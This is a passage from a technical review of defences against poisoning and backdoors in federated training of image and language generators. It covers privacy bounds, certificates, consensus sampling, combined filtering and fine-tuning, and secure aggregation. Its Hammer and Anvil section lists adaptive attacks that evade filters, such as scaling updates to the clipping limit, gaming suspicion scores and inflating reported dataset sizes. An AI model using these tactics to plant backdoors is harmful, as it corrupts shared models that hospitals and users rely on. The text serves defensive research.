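| $\epsilon$ | Malicious clients | Factor | Highest probability with the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 0.020 |
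| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | No limit |
| 8 | 1 | 2,981 | No limit |

In the last two rows the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. The bound is more useful for outcomes that honest training almost never produces. If an honest model has a one in a billion chance of drawing a particular scan in response to a particular trigger, an $\epsilon$ of 8 still limits the chance under attack to about three in a million. Client-level privacy is therefore better suited to preventing the theft of images than a general loss of quality, which can easily happen without an attacker.

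For outcomes this rare, however, $\delta$ is no longer negligible. Xie and colleagues follow a common rule that sets it near $1/N^{1.1}$ for $N$ clients. With 200 clients, $\delta$ is 0.0029, and for three attackers at an $\epsilon$ of 1 the allowance grows to 0.032, more than the 0.020 in the table. With five hospitals, the rule gives a $\delta$ of 0.17, which would be too large to be useful. A small federation needs a much smaller $\delta$, which requires more noise.

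### What noise costs a generator

The server adds noise to every weight, so large models suffer most. The noise in the average has a length of about $\sigma S\sqrt{d}/m$, where $d$ is the number of weights, while the average update can't be longer than $S$. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise compares with the longest possible average update as follows:

| What clients send | 5 clients per round | 1,000 clients per round |
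|---|---|---|
| 50 million weights (a diffusion model) | 1,400 times as long | 7 times |
| 3.4 million values (a LoRA update) | 370 times | 1.8 times |

Noise partly cancels over many rounds while honest updates accumulate, so training may still work at a ratio of 7, but probably not at 1,400. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) rejected client-level privacy for this sort of federation, saying that with five clients per round it gives an unusably large $\epsilon$ whatever the noise. In fact, enough noise would always lower $\epsilon$, but it would leave little of the model. Large federations also get a lower $\epsilon$ for the same noise, because a phone that the server picks in one round out of a hundred has less influence on the result than a hospital that takes part every time.

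Clipping can harm a model even without added noise, as it did with Gan and colleagues' diffusion model. But one trial is not enough to tell whether clipping itself or a badly chosen limit caused the harm. The right limit, $S$, is hard to find because too low a limit removes some of what honest participants' models have learned, while raising it increases the noise in proportion to $S$.

*DP-LAC* (2026) addresses this problem for language models by adjusting the limit during fine-tuning, without adding settings of its own. Trying out several limits weakens privacy because each trial uses the clients' data, and a limit that suits the start of training may not suit the end. With 1,000 clients, and counting the privacy loss from tuning, DP-LAC did 6.6% better on average than earlier adaptive private methods. That figure does not compare it with training that adds no noise.

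Image generators are further from combining strong privacy with good output. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026), which studies centralised training, reports that strong privacy can overwhelm the learning signal and that fine detail such as faces suffers most. *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) achieves good images with federated training, but its formal guarantee is weak. It protects each image by mixing in noise up to step 400 of the usual 1,000, at which point the image still has 44% of its original strength. For the kinds of image that were scarce in a client's data, the FID was 17.3, compared with 15.6 without privacy and 23.7 for a client training alone.

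The $\epsilon$ for a whole image of 784 pixels was 95. Since $e^{95}$ has 42 digits, that guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the method may still make reconstruction harder in practice. The method protects the content of images but does not limit the influence of a client that ignores the procedure.

Some of the harm that noise does to the model is avoidable. In the breast-imaging study, the server added noise to every number in the model, including a text encoder that no client was training, which made the encoder worse for no benefit. A server that shares LoRA updates should add noise only to those updates.

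### Certificates and votes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attacker within stated limits can change a given answer. Xie and colleagues derive such a certificate for classifiers from client-level privacy. If the model's average confidence is $F_A$ in its preferred class and $F_B$ in the runner-up, then, leaving $\delta$ aside, the preferred class stays on top for any number of malicious clients below

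$$K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B} .$$

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.63 and confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, $K$ is 3.6, so the answer is safe from up to three malicious clients. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, it is safe from only one.

A smaller $\epsilon$ helps up to a point, after which the noise lowers the model's confidence so much that the certificate shrinks again. In the experiments, the best result on handwritten zeros and ones covered about four malicious clients out of 200. More varied client data lowered that number. The certificate doesn't apply to a single trained model, because the averages in the formula also run over the randomness of training. Xie and colleagues estimated those averages from 1,000 separately trained models.

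Training several models on separate groups of clients and taking a vote among them gives a different kind of certificate. Suppose 45 clients are split into 15 groups that each train a classifier. Three malicious clients can corrupt at most three of the 15 models. If 11 models predict "cat" and 4 predict "dog", the attackers can change the vote to 8 against 7 at worst, and "cat" still wins. This holds whatever the attackers know and however they adapt, because nothing passes from one group to another. Xie and colleagues mention a version with 500 models trained on overlapping subsets of clients.

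The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. If five hospitals each formed their own group, each would train alone, which is no longer federated learning.

Voting also requires that different models can give the same answer. Fifteen generators asked for a chest X-ray will produce 15 different images, and each will get one vote. Averaging the images would blur them, and picking one at random would return a spoiled model's image a fifth of the time. Long texts rarely match either. Language models could vote on one token at a time, but the certificate would then have to hold at every token.

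Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace matching answers with matching probabilities. Their method draws an output from a randomly chosen model and asks all the models how likely they were to produce it. With three models, of which two are assumed safe, it accepts the output with a probability of

$$\frac{\text{average of the two lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all three}} .$$

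An ordinary output to which three models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 has a 75% chance of being accepted, while a planted image that one model produces half the time and the others practically never has almost no chance. The method gives no answer after rejecting $R$ outputs.

For any kind of harmful output, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the two safest models, and nobody has to define "harmful" or know which models are safe. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of the three models to get it through.

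In a small test, two sources were ordinary samples from an image model and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 prompts. It left 37% of the prompts unanswered with $R = 1$ and none with $R = 4$. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and models trained at different hospitals would also differ. If the two safe models overlapped by a fifth, then under the paper's bound, keeping unanswered prompts below 10% would require an $R$ of 22, which would also multiply the permitted risk by 22.

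The method needs the exact probability of an output. Language models and image generators that work token by token can compute it, but a GAN can't, and estimating it for a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. Each output can also leak up to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a secret, or 2.3 bits with $R = 4$, so 29 outputs could in principle leak the whole 67-bit card number. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks which models' outputs fail and excludes those models, so the defence must again recognise the attacker.

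### Hammer and Anvil

Without a certificate, a server can still combine defences so that each covers the other's weakness. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) bases such a combination on how far malicious updates lie from honest ones on average.

- Aggregation rules and outlier detectors (the anvil) work best against distant updates, which are easy to spot or to cap. Any rule that lets the model learn at all must accept updates that are close enough.
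- Fine-tuning the aggregated model on clean data (the hammer) works best against close updates. They leave a weak backdoor, which a little training can erase without ruining the model.

A distance rule or fine-tuning alone leaves a range of distances at which a backdoor gets through. Combining them can still leave a gap. If the rule stops everything further away than 5 and fine-tuning erases everything closer than 3, the attacker aims for 4. If fine-tuning could erase everything closer than 6, the two defences would overlap and close the gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences overlap in this way.

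The fine-tuning step varies the learning rate sharply and clips the gradients, because fine-tuning without clipping often destroyed the model. It used 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client held.

To test the idea, they built an attacker who knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. The attack depends on the rule:

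- **Norm clipping:** the attacker scales its update to the exact limit.
- **Krum:** all malicious clients send the same update, so that each has close neighbours. The attacker then moves it towards the honest average until a private simulation of Krum selects it.
- **Multi-Metrics:** the attacker trains its update to lower its own suspicion score and raise those of the honest clients.
- **Fine-tuning alone:** the attacker enlarges its update until removing the backdoor would also wreck the model.

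The tests used 20 clients and a CIFAR-10 classifier. A defence counts as broken once the backdoor works about half the time. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of the group averages. The last two columns describe the combination at the point where it broke, or with eight malicious clients if it never broke.

| Server's rule | Attackers needed, rule alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
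|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |

Fine-tuning on its own failed against one attacker. The three strongest combinations also held on non-IID data and on handwritten digits.

These are strong results against a very well-informed attacker, but "undefeated", as Fenaux and colleagues put it, depends on the threshold. A backdoor that works 36% of the time would be serious in most applications. The safest combination is also less accurate than an undefended model under attack, which reached 83% to 85%.

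The two rules that only cap or dilute each update, norm clipping and median-of-means, did worst, even with fine-tuning. A cap without noise gives no guarantee, and a single client that stayed within the limit made its backdoor work 90% of the time. A defence that caps the length of each update also needs to cap its weight in the average. Multi-Metrics, like federated averaging, weights each update it accepts by the number of examples the client reports, so an attacker can take over the model by claiming a huge dataset.

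The theory's weak point is that it relies on distance. Fenaux and colleagues reuse the attack designed for each aggregation rule, arguing that the furthest update the rule accepts must also be the hardest to erase. That need not be true, since Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor survived safety training only if the attacker added it gradually, although the total change to the weights was the same either way. An attacker who simulated the fine-tuning and trained the backdoor to survive it would be a harder test.

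Nobody appears to have tried the combination on a generator. The hospitals' server would need its own clean images, and it couldn't use accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning, the way Fenaux and colleagues do. The most similar work is Ye and colleagues' repair of language models after training.

### Planning for the attacker's best response

The server can use game theory to choose a defence's settings. It picks the setting that gives the best outcome if the attacker sees the choice and responds as harmfully as possible.

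For example, suppose a server with ten clients has to set a clipping limit. Nine honest clients each push the model forward by 1, and the tenth pushes it backwards as far as the limit allows.

| Clipping limit | Average progress per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |

The server should set the limit at 1. It then loses a fifth of its progress to the attacker, but the attacker gains nothing by learning the limit, because the server already assumes the attacker knows it.

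FedGame, a defence for classifiers by Jia and colleagues, treats backdoor attacks as a game of this kind, in which the attacker changes strategy during training. Gan and colleagues cite it as a possible way to strengthen Multi-Krum with adaptive thresholds. The answer to such a game is only as good as the server's assumption about the attacker's goal. In the example, the attacker wants to stop the model from learning. The limit of 1 is not designed for a data thief, who wants the model to work well and would willingly push forwards, with a few private images added.

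The server also has to guess how many clients are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) calculated the damage from a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. If the guess is too low, there may be no limit to the damage. Suppose a server with ten clients drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the other six. If three attackers each send a value of one million, one of those values stays in the average and raises it above 160,000.

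Guessing too high costs accuracy. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, a rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ can't guarantee a squared error below

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 20 clients and one attacker, this minimum is 0.06 if the server guesses correctly and 0.73 if it prepares for eight, 13 times as much. A combination of known rules comes within a constant factor of the minimum, although the proven factor is as large as 84. The result concerns untargeted attacks, so it doesn't say how the guess affects a backdoor.

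With client-level privacy, each additional attacker weakens the guarantee by a further factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, so the guarantee does not fail abruptly once attackers exceed a certain number. The server sets $\epsilon$ without guessing how many attackers there are.

### Hiding updates from the server and from the filter

Clients in a federation can protect their privacy from a curious server by hiding their individual updates, but the server then can't inspect each update to filter out malicious ones.

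Secure aggregation hides each client's update with random masks. Suppose two clients want to send 3 and 5. They agree on a secret number, say 100, which one adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 103 and −95, which reveal neither original number but still sum to 8. With more clients, every pair shares a mask. Five hospitals need 10 masks, but 1,000 phones need 499,500, and Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, criticise this quadratic growth as unsuitable for small devices.

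If one of two clients sends 5,000 instead of 5 and the other sends 3, the server sees only the sum, 5,003, and can't tell which client sent the large value. This rules out most filters. It also rules out ordinary client-level privacy, because the server can't clip an update it can't see. Clients would have to clip their own updates, which a malicious client won't do.

**Proofs that an update is within bounds** make it possible to enforce the clipping limit on hidden updates. The client attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is no longer than the limit. Herath and colleagues describe two such systems: ELSA, which uses range proofs with two servers, and another that uses zero-knowledge proofs and requires substantial computation. Fenaux and colleagues consider proofs of an update's length efficient enough for practical use, but such a proof would not have stopped their attacker, who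 stayed within the limit.

With **aggregation in groups**, the server sees only the sum of each group's updates and filters out suspicious groups. Larger groups hide their members' updates better but weaken the filter. Krum can tolerate eight attackers among 20 separate clients, but only three groups containing attackers if the clients form ten groups of two, and none if they form four groups of five. Rejecting a group also discards its honest members' updates, and an attacker's update stands out less once the server has averaged it with four honest ones.

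Two servers can share the work so that neither sees a whole update. In LSFL, the scheme that Herath and colleagues set out to repair, a client sends server A its update plus random noise and sends server B its update minus the same noise. If the update is 4 and the noise is 10, A receives 14 and B receives −6. To help find outliers, B halves its number, subtracts the new shared average (say 5), and sends the result, −8, to A.

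That reveals the secret to anyone who knows the average. A adds 5 to −8 and doubles the result to get −6, then averages −6 with its own 14 to recover the 4. A single client that colludes with A can supply the missing information and expose everyone's updates. To prevent this, DSFL mixes clients into groups, and it adds or removes credit according to how far each group strays. Its tests included up to 30% malicious clients, which sent noise or inverted updates. An attacker that behaved well until it had built up credit would be harder to handle.

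**Trusted hardware** lets the server run any filter inside a sealed part of its processor that even the operator can't read. Clients then have to trust the manufacturer, and Herath and colleagues note that such systems depend on particular hardware and may not scale to large federations. Running a filter this way doesn't make it better at catching malicious updates, so an update that gets past Krum on an ordinary computer will get past it there too.

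Limits and noise are more compatible with secrecy than filters are, because they don't require anyone to judge individual updates. Xie and colleagues mention a scheme called cpSGD in which each client clips its own update and adds a share of the noise before sending it. A server could limit each participant's influence while seeing only the noisy sum, if proofs of length kept malicious clients within the limit and honest clients added enough noise to make up for any that added none. The noise might be tolerable for a language model that thousands of phones fine-tune with LoRA, but for a diffusion model shared by five hospitals, current methods would need so much noise that the model would be of little use.
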